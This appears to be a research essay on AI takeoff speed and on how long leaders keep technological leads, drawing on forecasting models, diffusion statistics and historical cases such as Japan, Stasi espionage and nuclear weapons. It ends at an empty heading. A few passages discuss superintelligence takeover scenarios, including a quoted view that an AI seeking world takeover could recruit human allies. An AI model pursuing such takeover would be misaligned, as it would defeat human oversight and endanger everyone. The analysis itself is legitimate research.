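The AI Futures Project's model follows the company with the best AI. Its inputs are that company's computing power and research staff, and its main output is how much AI speeds up the company's software research. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company could reach this milestone without selling the AI to anyone.

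Once AI can write all the code, progress depends more on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. When AI has better taste than the best human researchers, the company no longer needs humans for this work, and the last stage leads to superintelligence.

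The speed of this last stage depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If each took 0.7 times as long, all the doublings until the technology reached some limit would together take only about 3.3 times as long as the first. This is the same kind of sum as for Yudkowsky's compiler. Under the group's median assumptions in December 2025, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if only research taste improved. Doublings got shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. The company's supply of chips also grows in the model, so a takeoff can happen even when better taste alone would not cause one.

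Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. The step took less than a year in 26 percent of the simulations and less than three years in 43 percent. Using judgement, Lifland raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip factories and the wider economy. The model has no physical production that could speed the company up or hold it back.

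In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts much earlier. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by then.

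They kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date in those simulations for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

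This is fairly strong evidence that research at one leading company, Anthropic, is accelerating. Whether its lead is growing depends on its rivals. If Anthropic alone worked 1.7 times as fast for a year, it would gain about eight months of ordinary progress on everyone else. If the runner-up was six months behind at the old pace and sped up equally, it would cover that distance in about three and a half months.

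The group discusses rivals in *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025, where a fictional company called OpenBrain leads other companies by three to nine months. A lead of that length could cover the whole step from superhuman researchers to superintelligence in the fastest simulations, but would cover only a small part of it in the slow ones. Lifland and colleagues also warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the AI itself. Such a theft could remove most of a lead, but the takeoff model doesn't include it.

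### What happens when a result is carried across

| | What grows | Rivals | When a new ability comes into use | Leaks | What limits physical production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's test | World output | Not specified | Early enough to raise world output before the fastest growth | Not specified | Not specified |
| Davidson's 2023 model | One world economy | None | Once AI can do a task and there are chips to run it | None needed, since all share one technology | Spending on chips, chip research and the growth of other capital |
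| GATE | One world economy | None | Once AI can do a task and there are chips to run it | None needed, since all share one technology | Investment, and the extra cost of expanding fast |
| AI Futures Project's model | The leading AI company | None in the model | At once inside the company; wider use left out | Left out | Chip supply follows a forecast; factories left out |

Christiano's test measures the speed of takeoff, though people sometimes mistake it for a test of whether power will be spread out. In the example of countries A and B, which start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, combined output doubles over the four years between year 26 and year 30, and first doubles within a single year after year 31. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, yet A's share rises from 77 percent at the start of the four-year doubling to 95 percent at the end of the one-year doubling. World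 output could follow the same path if the two countries shared all their technology and kept their original shares.

Even in a slow takeoff, one company could come to produce more than everyone else combined. Suppose the company's output doubles every nine months while the rest of the world's output stays constant. At the end of the first four-year period in which world output doubles, the company produces slightly more than half of it. The first one-year doubling of world output begins later, when the company produces about two thirds.

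If the company doubled every month instead, it would make up only about 0.02 percent of world output at the start of the year in which world output first doubled. Anthropic's share is already higher than that. The effect on world output would be almost invisible until the last few months, much as Yudkowsky expected. But a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's definition need not be local, because thousands of companies could get a powerful AI at the same moment and all grow suddenly.

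Forecasters make the opposite mistake when they treat a forecast for one company as a forecast for the economy. If AI made Anthropic's research ten times faster and its sales rose tenfold as a result, world output would still rise by less than 1 percent. To go from predicting a superhuman AI researcher to predicting a doubling of world output, a forecaster also has to estimate whether the company will sell its best AI, how long customers will take to reorganise their work, and how soon robots and factories can multiply.

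The AI Futures Project also tried a forecasting method based on customer spending. It extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, until it reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, but admits there is something silly about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry has levelled off. Reaching that revenue would also require customers almost everywhere to be paying for AI within five years.

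### Poorer countries that follow ten years late

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models diffusion as a delay between two groups of countries. Rich countries and China automate first. The other low- and middle-income countries, where 5.4 billion people live, follow the same path of automation *D* years later.

The delay comes from costs. A business automates a task once a machine can do it for less than a person, and machines keep getting cheaper. Suppose that in a rich country a task costs $10 when a person does it and $80 when a machine does. If the machine's cost halves every three years, it matches the person's after three halvings, or nine years. In a poorer country the person costs only $2, while the machine costs $160 because loans are expensive and the power supply is unreliable. The machine's cost has to fall 80-fold there, which takes 6.3 halvings, or 19 years.

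In the rich country the machine cost 8 times as much as the person, and in the poorer one 80 times as much, a tenfold disadvantage. The general rule is

*D* = (halving time of machine costs) × log₂(cost disadvantage)

With a halving time of three years and a tenfold disadvantage, *D* is 3 × 3.32, or about 10 years. The disadvantage depends on the cost of getting the task done, not on pay alone. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but also get through fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs much less than pay does.

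Nobody has measured the halving time or the disadvantage directly. Latham-Proença inferred the 10 years mainly from how late earlier technologies reached poor countries and how little those countries then used them, working backwards to the costs that would produce such a lag.

In the central case, the rich countries take 15 years to automate all the remaining human work, and their growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year. The 18 percent comes from a published simulation in which the economy invests 56 percent of its output, so it is conditional on people saving far more than they do now. The poorer countries get the same extra 16 percentage points of growth 10 years late. To find out what the delay costs them, Latham-Proença compares their incomes with what they would be if the extra growth arrived without delay. By year 25 both paths have received the full boost, but the path without delay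 has had it for 10 years longer, and the ratio between them is

e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

Growth of 16 percent doubles income about every 4.3 years, so income doubles 2.3 times in 10 years. A 10-year lag therefore leaves incomes at about a fifth of the no-lag level. This calculation uses the same 2^(*L*/*D*) rule as before, but *L* is now the lag instead of the lead.

People in the delayed countries still become much richer than they are today, even with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay. Under the model's equations, their average income rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 after 25 years with the delay. It would reach about $108,000 without the delay, and roughly $8,000 if AI added nothing to growth. Latham-Proença estimates that shortening the delay by one year would be worth about $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of a year's world output.

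These results depend heavily on how far automation goes, and also on how fast machine costs fall. If machines take over only half of the work that humans now do, growth peaks at 7.7 percent and the delay leaves incomes at about 57 percent of the no-lag level. If machine costs halve every 18 months instead of every three years, the lag shrinks to five years and the final ratio falls from 4.95 to 2.2, provided growth still ends up at 18 percent. This gives some support to the idea that lags shrink when technology speeds up, but only when high costs keep businesses from automating. Faster progress might do little for a country short of electricity or engineers.

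The model leaves out trade, foreign investment and the ownership of AI companies, any of which could narrow or widen the gap. Latham-Proença expects demand for minerals and tourism to help some poor countries, but doubts that their clothing factories could compete with automated ones. The lag also refers only to the use of machines, so a country in the model could catch up completely while buying every robot from abroad.

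Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected to the assumption that poorer countries follow the same curve. Many of them have still not fully adopted electricity or the effective use of computers, generations after these technologies first appeared. The few countries that did catch up usually began by using low wages to sell exports, then reinvested what they earned. If AI does the low-wage work, countries that try to catch up later may lose that route.

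Latham-Proença agreed that the assumption was probably too optimistic. Poor infrastructure, conflict or weak institutions could permanently limit a country's automation, which the model could represent with a lower ceiling. Latham-Proença kept the common curve for simplicity and argued that a lower ceiling would only strengthen the case for helping poorer countries catch up.

If the poorer countries follow the leaders with a fixed lag, the ratio between their incomes stops growing at 4.95 once both sides have finished automating. If the poorer countries instead stopped automating halfway, they would grow at most at about 7.7 percent a year while the leaders grew at 18 percent, and the ratio would nearly triple every decade for as long as those rates lasted.

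## Historical cases of leaders and followers

Andersen doubted that poorer countries would follow the leaders with a fixed lag, because many countries never caught up with industrial Britain. Others caught up within about a century, although the British government tried to stop them. These two groups, and a few later cases of catching up, help show what a follower can buy or steal and what it has to learn for itself.

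### How industry spread from Britain

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 2 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 23 percent in 1880. The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, and Germany had by 1913. Britain, the first industrial country, never came close to half of world manufacturing. Forethought cites an eightfold rise in Britain's share of total world output, but those three doublings took four centuries.

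Parliament had tried to keep the new industries at home, passing about ten laws for this purpose between 1695 and 1799, which Jeremy (1977) lists in *Damming the Flood*. A law of 1718 forbade artisans to go overseas and ordered those who had already left to return, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history. Later laws covered machinery. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, warned that nobody could export a machine used in the cotton, steel or iron industries, or any part, model or plan of one. Another set a penalty of £100 for captains who knowingly carried banned tools. The mathematician Charles Babbage explained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* (1832) that the government feared foreigners would use the machines to compete with British manufacturers. He objected that the export ban sacrificed machine makers' interests.

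Foreign governments recruited British workers. John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he learned how English industries worked, obtained samples and tools, and enticed experienced workers to France.

Some artisans probably lied to get out of England. Jeremy quotes a letter that the cutler Samuel Mearbeck sent from Boston in 1817. American customs officers had asked him how he left England with his tools without taking a false oath. They laughed and wrote down his answer, a line from a satirical poem: "He that imposes an oath makes it, not he who for convenience takes it."

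In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that the ban on emigration had failed. In resolutions printed in Hansard, it said that many able artisans had gone abroad and that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, for any law to stop a determined one. The ban had even kept some artisans abroad who wanted to come home, because they wrongly believed that they would be punished. Parliament repealed it that year but kept restrictions on machinery until 1843. Jeremy shows from government records that officials could no longer enforce those restrictions by then.

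People mattered more than machines in spreading technology because much of the knowledge was tacit. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire in 1771. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship with Arkwright's business partner, sailed to America in 1789 and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, 19 years after Arkwright's mill opened. If economies double every 30 years, a 19-year lead makes the leader about 55 percent larger than an otherwise identical follower. But this lead is for a single mill, and the United States did not overtake Britain in manufacturing until about 1900, by which time it also had far more people.

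After 1843 anyone with the money could buy British machines, so secrecy cannot explain why most of the world took so much longer to adopt them. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) calculate that in 1911 Britain and the United States still had 61 percent of the world's factory cotton spindles, while all the countries outside the industrial core together had 22 percent.

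In 1800, output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. A growth difference of only 0.7 percentage points a year can widen a gap that much over two centuries. Historians call this pattern the Great Divergence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a second one.

### How Japan learned to use foreign technology

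Japan was the first non-Western country to industrialise. American warships forced it to open to foreigners in 1854, and four years later it began to trade with the West. For the next 25 years, trade did little for Japanese industry, and manufactured goods made up only about a quarter of exports until 1883. The share rose to about 60 percent by 1896 and stayed near that level for decades. Juhász and colleagues found no comparable shift in any other economy they studied.

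According to one study, the main obstacle for Japan was probably that its businesspeople could not read about modern machines. In 1870, 84 percent of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could have found 71 technical books in the libraries it covered, and a Japanese reader was not much better off.

Translators first needed a vocabulary, since Japanese had no words for the steam engine or the telegraph. Government translators built new words from Chinese characters that educated people already knew, because spelling out the foreign word would not have told readers what it meant. The telegraph, for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message". Everyone also had to use the same new words, so the government published English-Japanese dictionaries, including a small one in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. Before the 1860s,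 about 100 new words had entered the language each year. After the larger dictionary came out, the number rose to more than 1,000 a year.

The lack of a dictionary helped delay Japan's first modern cotton mill. A local lord had obtained an English book on cotton spinning. Nobody could translate it directly into Japanese, so he had it translated into Dutch, which his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu could read. The translation alone took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa and 96 years after Arkwright's.

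Japanese translators completed only eight translations of Western technical books between 1500 and 1860. By 1900 the total had reached 608. About three quarters of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify from the 1870s and early 1880s were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a competitor could paraphrase one and sell the paraphrase. By 1890 there were more technical books of all kinds in Japanese than in any other language except English and French.

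The government also paid for knowledge that books leave out. One purchasing agent said that Japan should bring back a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, as well as a dead one. Japan hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, for a total of more than 9,500 person-years, and sent students and officials abroad. Large Japanese mills trained their workers partly with translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British machine maker. Selling machines spread some of the know-how needed to use them, as opponents of machine exports had feared.

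Juhász and colleagues tested whether technical books made a difference by comparing industries. Using 460 English manuals, they measured how closely the wording for each industry resembled that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A manual on cotton spinning shares many words with those patents, while one on charcoal shares few. If access to written knowledge mattered, Japan should have done best in industries like cotton, and only after the books became available.

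The data fit both predictions. Between 1880 and 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. An industry one standard deviation above average scores higher than about five in six industries. The link appears only from the 1890s. It is similar but weaker in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, and absent on average in other regions.

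This is good evidence that Japan needed more than open trade, but it does not isolate the effect of the books. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890, so many more young workers could read by the time more books were available. Japan's government also had money to spend. After a land tax reform, it collected about eight times as much tax per person as China's did in 1884. Juhász and colleagues treat written knowledge as necessary but not sufficient.

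Once these pieces were in place, Japan caught up quickly in cotton. By 1910, 43 years after the first Japanese mill opened, Japanese textile and weaving mills produced 96 and 98 percent as much per unit of capital as British ones, while Chinese mills produced 79 and 66 percent as much. Japan caught up in this leading industry in less time than its income per person took to double, which was about 50 years at the late nineteenth-century growth rate of about 1.4 percent a year.

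### What spying did for East Germany

Japan could buy most of the technology it wanted, but East Germany often could not, because Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc during the Cold War. East Germany relied increasingly on the Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, to acquire it. At the end of 1988 the Stasi's science and technology section had only about 260 full-time staff, but it had informants throughout West German industry. Many were ordinary engineers rather than leaders in their fields.

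A database of what these informants sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match each piece to an industry. They compared the flow of information with later changes in the productivity gap between the same industries in East and West Germany, allowing for each side's own research and the initial gap.

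A 2017 working paper estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information narrowed an industry's gap by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF (2022), an American technology policy think tank, puts the later estimate at 7.3 points.

The link between spying and productivity looks causal, and not just a result of the Stasi spying most on industries that would have caught up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson found somewhat larger effects than in their main estimate when they counted only information from informants who were already in place at the start, and also when they used cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if it helped only East Germany.

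The overall benefit is less certain. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson credit two decades of spying with a benefit of 13.3 percent. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, that is worth about seven years of progress, or a fifth of a doubling. They had estimated a much smaller benefit in the working paper, where the average gap in 1989 was 189 percent and would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger without spying.

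Some industries gained far more from spying than the average. In electronics, the working paper put West Germany's productivity lead at 416 percent and estimated that it would have been 562 percent without espionage.

Theft also seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research, since industries that received more stolen information produced fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis considered the programme a failure, arguing that secretive spying clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success because productivity rose. Both could be right, since the spying helped East Germany keep up with West German technology but may have made it worse at inventing its own.

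Industries already close to the West German level gained more, much as in Japan, where technical books were useful once there were people who could apply them. But the study does not establish why most of the gap remained. Missing know-how, the Western embargo and the weak incentives of a planned economy probably all contributed.

### Bombs, rockets and missiles

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compiled the dates on which countries acquired six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important. Governments had guarded these technologies much more closely than they had guarded cotton mills.

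| Technology | First | Second | Lag | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
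| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

A fission bomb splits heavy atoms, and a fusion bomb gets much of its power from joining light ones. The Soviet date for the fusion bomb depends on whether one counts a 1953 test that got most of its power from fission. The 36-month lag runs to the first true Soviet fusion bomb, in 1955.

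Bostrom concluded that the leader in such a project is typically a few months to a few years ahead. He then compared this lead with the time AI might take to go from human level to far beyond it. If the transition took days, two projects would hardly ever be close enough to go through it at the same time. If it took decades, several almost certainly would. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

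Two projects could end up far apart even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with slow progress for nine months and very fast progress for the last three, once the AI itself is doing most of the work. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the fast phase.

The lags in the table were much shorter than the time economies took to double. At a doubling time of 30 years, even the longest lag, 60 months, makes the leader's economy only 12 percent larger. If economies doubled every year, the same lag would make it 32 times as large, while a one-month lag would make it only 6 percent larger. Six examples with such different lags are a weak basis for predicting how large the leader's advantage would then be.

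The table also shows that the lag depends heavily on which follower one counts. The United States put a person in space within a month of the Soviet Union, but the third country to do so took 42 years. Britain got its long-range missiles sooner by buying them from the United States instead of developing them itself. One fast follower is enough to prevent the leader from having a monopoly, but other countries may still be far behind.

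The fission bomb shows most clearly what held followers back. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes it as something of a natural experiment, since all five major powers in the Second World War tried to build one. The basic ideas spread easily. Once scientists knew that uranium atoms could split, several independently saw within about a week that a chain reaction was possible, and a French team soon published the evidence. Building the bomb was much harder. At its peak the American programme employed about one in a thousand Americans, and constructing the plants took far more labour than the science did.

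Attempts at secrecy sometimes revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists were disappearing from the journals, and realised that the United States must be working on a bomb. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the American government published a general account of the project. When it released the account a second time, it removed a sentence about a problem in running reactors. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

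Spies gave the Soviet Union much more, perhaps 10,000 pages. Ord reports that people often estimate the spying saved one to two years, so without it the lag might have been five or six years instead of four. The most valuable secret may have been that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, which the Soviet programme learned in March 1943. The Soviet Union was also short of uranium, and according to the head of its programme, uranium captured in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

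Britain helped start the American atomic bomb project and sent scientists to work on it, but tested its own bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. This suggests that once the basic design was known, money, materials and political priority mattered more than further secret information.

America's four-year nuclear monopoly did not lead to world domination. Bostrom thought the United States might have been able to achieve this, for example by threatening to destroy any rival nuclear programme. One participant in the online discussion under KatjaGrace's post on the chapter doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace thought American dominance was plausible but pointed out that the United States was already a large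 fraction of the world, and that no small group inside the project could easily have taken control.

Bostrom also gives an example closer to software: public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academic researchers discovered them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. China, in contrast, kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, because foreigners could not create silkworms themselves and had to smuggle out the eggs.

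### What a handful of cases can show

A few cases can refute a general rule. Slater's mill shows that a ban on emigration does not always keep know-how at home, and Japan's experience before 1883 shows that open trade does not always bring industry. But we cannot estimate how long a typical lead lasts from cases chosen for their fame.

The choice of cases probably biases the lags in both directions. Bostrom's six technologies come from a contest between two superpowers that wanted the same things and could afford them, so it is not surprising that the runner-up was often quick. A technology that no rival tried to copy would be unlikely to appear on such a list. Well-kept secrets are also easy to miss. If the British government had never acknowledged its work on cryptography, the academics would have appeared to be first.

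Japan is a single case, and researchers study it largely because it succeeded. Juhász and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing Japan with many regions that did not industrialise, but only Japan had a sudden surge of technical translation. The East German evidence covers many industries but only one pair of countries, which shared a language.

All these cases also come from a world in which large economies took decades to double and people did the copying. They give some idea of why followers are slow, but they can't show whether copying would speed up along with growth, the question Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about. Kokotajlo acknowledged this kind of limit in his 2019 essay, which he called an argument by analogy and, at best, one argument among many.

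Counterexamples are also easy to find. A commenter on Grace's post cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of the defenders and that many local rebels had fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo thought the comparison still held, because an AI trying to take over the world could find human allies too.

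## Statistics on adoption across countries

Cotton mills and atomic bombs are famous cases and may not be typical, so economists have also collected records of how much dozens of countries used the same technologies, in some cases over two centuries. The records cover many slow and unremarkable adopters as well as successes like Japan.

A country can be late to get a technology or slow to spread it after it arrives. The adoption lag is the time from invention to arrival, and the intensity of use is how widely the country uses the technology once it has it. Suppose the telephone, invented in 1876, reaches a country in 1900, but by 1980 only one household in fifty has one. The adoption lag is 24 years, which is fairly short, but the intensity of use is very low.

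### Working out when a technology arrived

For most technologies, the surviving records usually give yearly totals, such as the tonnage of a country's steamships or the number of its telephones, but not the date the technology arrived. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that date from how the totals changed over time.

Use of a new technology grows very quickly at first, because each improved version adds a lot to the few already in use. Growth then slows to a steadier pace. If two countries are otherwise alike and the curve of one is flattening faster, the technology probably arrived there more recently. With *t* for the current year and *T* for the year of arrival, the equation is roughly

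log of use = country's own level + log of output + steady trend + *b* × [0.3 × ln(*t* − *T*) − 0.7 × log of output per person]

The term ln(*t* − *T*) produces the bend. It rises by about 0.1 between the tenth and eleventh years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. Comin and Hobijn estimated the trend and *b* from American data, assumed that both were the same everywhere, and then looked for the *T* that best fitted each country. How much a country uses the technology doesn't affect the estimated arrival date, because the equation includes a separate level for each country.

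For steam and motor ships, with the invention dated to an American patent of 1788, the method gives arrival years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These years are inferred from how each country's fleet grew, not from when it first launched or bought a steamship. Japan had steamships decades before 1901, but its fleet grew, on average, like that of a country that began in that year. The curve also fits Japan's data poorly, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole fleet and the equation does not account for such losses.

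The study covers 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs and kept the 836 that gave plausible and precise adoption dates. For nearly a third of the pairs, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. This often happened when the records began too late to show the bend in the adoption curve, or when a war or the end of colonial rule had disrupted the curve.

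The average lag is 45 years in the published study and 47 in the draft. The draft also gives a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. In the draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation, differences between countries for 18 percent, and the two together for another 11 percent. The rest was unexplained. A forecaster estimating how long AI will take to reach a country would therefore learn more from the kind of technology AI resembles than from the country's record.

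Adoption lags have become much shorter. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster. This trend began long before the internet or the post-war growth of trade, and it was almost the same before and after 1950. Japan and later South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore shortened their lags relative to other industrial countries during their periods of very fast growth. In sub-Saharan Africa, air freight arrived 33 years later than in the average country, but the most recent technologies arrived only a year or two later.

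### How much of the income gap comes from late arrival

To estimate how much adoption lags reduce income, Comin and Hobijn assumed that countries differ only in how late they adopt technologies. If advances at the technological frontier raise incomes by 2 percent a year, a country that adopts everything 50 years late has an income lower by a factor of e^(0.02 × 50), or about 2.7. This is again the 2^(*L*/*D*) rule, with a doubling time of 35 years.

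They then compared these predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries. Adoption lags accounted for about a quarter of the income differences across all the countries, and for nearly all of the differences among rich countries. They consider a quarter to be a minimum, because the usable data on poor countries include few of the old technologies that took longest to arrive there. The estimate assumes that the model is right, and countries that are slow to adopt technology often have other problems that keep them poor.

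The measure also starts from the date of invention, so it includes the years before the technology was useful to anyone. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, puts the average lag for solar power at 56 years, counting from the first silicon solar cell in 1954. For decades solar power was too expensive to compete with ordinary power stations, even in the countries that invented it, so the lag does not mean that the inventors were 56 years ahead. Another way to measure a country's lag is to count how many years after the leader it reached the same level of use. Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, so by this measure it was 14 years behind.

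### Faster arrival, wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also estimated how intensively each country uses them. They estimated intensity from the height of each country's curve after the bend has flattened, first adjusting for income because richer countries buy more of almost everything. Low intensity therefore means that a country uses a technology less than expected for its income. They compared each country with the average of 17 Western countries, counting Japan as Western.

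The average lag was 42 years, with individual technologies ranging from 130 years for mechanical cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. Estimated intensity in non-Western countries averaged 47 percent of the Western level. The two measures moved in opposite directions over time. The table shows their trend values for technologies invented in three different years.

| Year of invention | Western lag | Non-Western lag | Non-Western intensity, as a share of Western |
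|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in arrival time shrank from 42 years to 3, while the difference in intensity of use more than doubled. The widening in intensity is less certain than the faster arrival, because individual technologies vary widely around the trend. For example, the average country's intensity was 27 percent of the Western level for cars but 78 percent for kidney transplants, a much later technology. Still, the widening remained when Comin and Mestieri let the shape of the curve differ between countries, changed their assumption about how use depends on income, or dropped years in which a newer technology was replacing an old one.

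*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This is consistent with the finding above because it describes convergence within a single technology as it ages. Poor countries can be catching up in their use of both telephones and computers and still be heading for a larger permanent gap in computers. The paper also found that use of a typical technology varies about five times as much between countries as income does, and that mostly the same countries lead in every technology.

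The gap in intensity has a much larger effect on income than the remaining gap in arrival. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the long-run ratio of Western to non-Western income is

e^(growth rate × difference in lags) × (1 ÷ relative intensity)^(1/0.7)

The exponent is 1/0.7 because an economy that uses technology well also produces more of the equipment and materials used in further production. If every technology had the lags and intensity in the last row of the table, and the frontier grew by 2 percent a year, adopting technologies three years earlier would make the West only 6 percent richer than the rest of the world. The difference in intensity would make it about seven and a half times as rich.

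Comin and Mestieri also used the model to simulate income growth from the Industrial Revolution onward. According to the historical estimates they use, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew 3.9-fold. In the simulation it grew 2.95-fold. Late arrival of technologies explained about half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, poorer countries were getting technologies sooner, and the ratio would have fallen back almost to its 1820 level by 2000 if the gap in how intensively countries used them had not widened.

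The match with history is impressive because the estimates come from data on technologies such as ships, telephones and tractors, and are not constrained to reproduce actual incomes. But the match depends on 25 technologies being representative of all the others. Intensity also combines everything that limits how much a country uses a technology, such as missing roads, expensive loans or a powerful industry that wants to keep a competitor out. Comin and Mestieri do not examine which of these matters most, so their results can't show whether cheap AI would remove the main obstacle or be held back by it.

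### What happens to a lag when growth speeds up

Intensity matters much more than arrival in these figures partly because the technological frontier was growing slowly. Before the Industrial Revolution, it grew by about 0.2 percent a year, so a 42-year lag made a country only about 8 percent poorer. Once growth reached 2 percent, the same lag made the leading countries 2.3 times as rich as the lagging one. In a simulation where adoption lags and intensities stayed at their old levels and only the frontier's growth sped up, the income gap between Western and other countries still grew 2.1-fold by 2000.

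A second acceleration in growth could have the same effect. If a fully automated economy grew by 18 percent a year, the three-year difference that leaves followers 6 percent poorer today would make the leaders about 1.7 times as rich as the followers. The model in which poorer countries automate ten years late likewise combines a lag from an era of slow growth with the growth rate of a fast one.

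Lags might shrink as growth speeds up. The statistics give some reason for optimism, since the difference in arrival fell from 42 years to 3 while growth in the typical Western country rose only from about 1.2 percent a year before 1913 to just under 2 percent afterwards. Measured in doubling times of the Western economies, the difference fell from about 0.7 to less than 0.1, which is better for followers than Hanson's assumption that a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. However, something other than faster growth must have caused most of the improvement, perhaps better communications and transport. Two centuries of data with only one great acceleration can hardly show whether faster growth would itself shorten lags.

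### Mobile networks as a possible exception

Fink and colleagues repeated Comin and Mestieri's analysis with six newer technologies added, including electric cars, wind power and three generations of mobile network. Across all 31 technologies, they estimated that the average lag was 41 years and that intensity in developing countries was 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. For technologies invented before 1990, they too found that the gap in intensity was wider for newer inventions.

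The pattern was different for mobile networks, with 4G (the fourth generation) reaching countries after two years on average. Intensity relative to advanced economies was 110 percent for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. Fink and colleagues interpret this as leapfrogging, in which poorer countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones, and as a sign that digital technology may narrow the old gaps.

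The data do not fully support that conclusion. For these three technologies, the study counted everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. A village with a 4G mast and no smartphones would count as fully covered. The old gap remains in the measures closer to actual use, with intensity at about 43 percent for mobile phones and 44 percent for the internet. The network figures are therefore good evidence that the infrastructure for using AI can now reach poor countries very quickly, but weak evidence that people there will use it as much as people in rich countries do.

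### How far research in one country helps another

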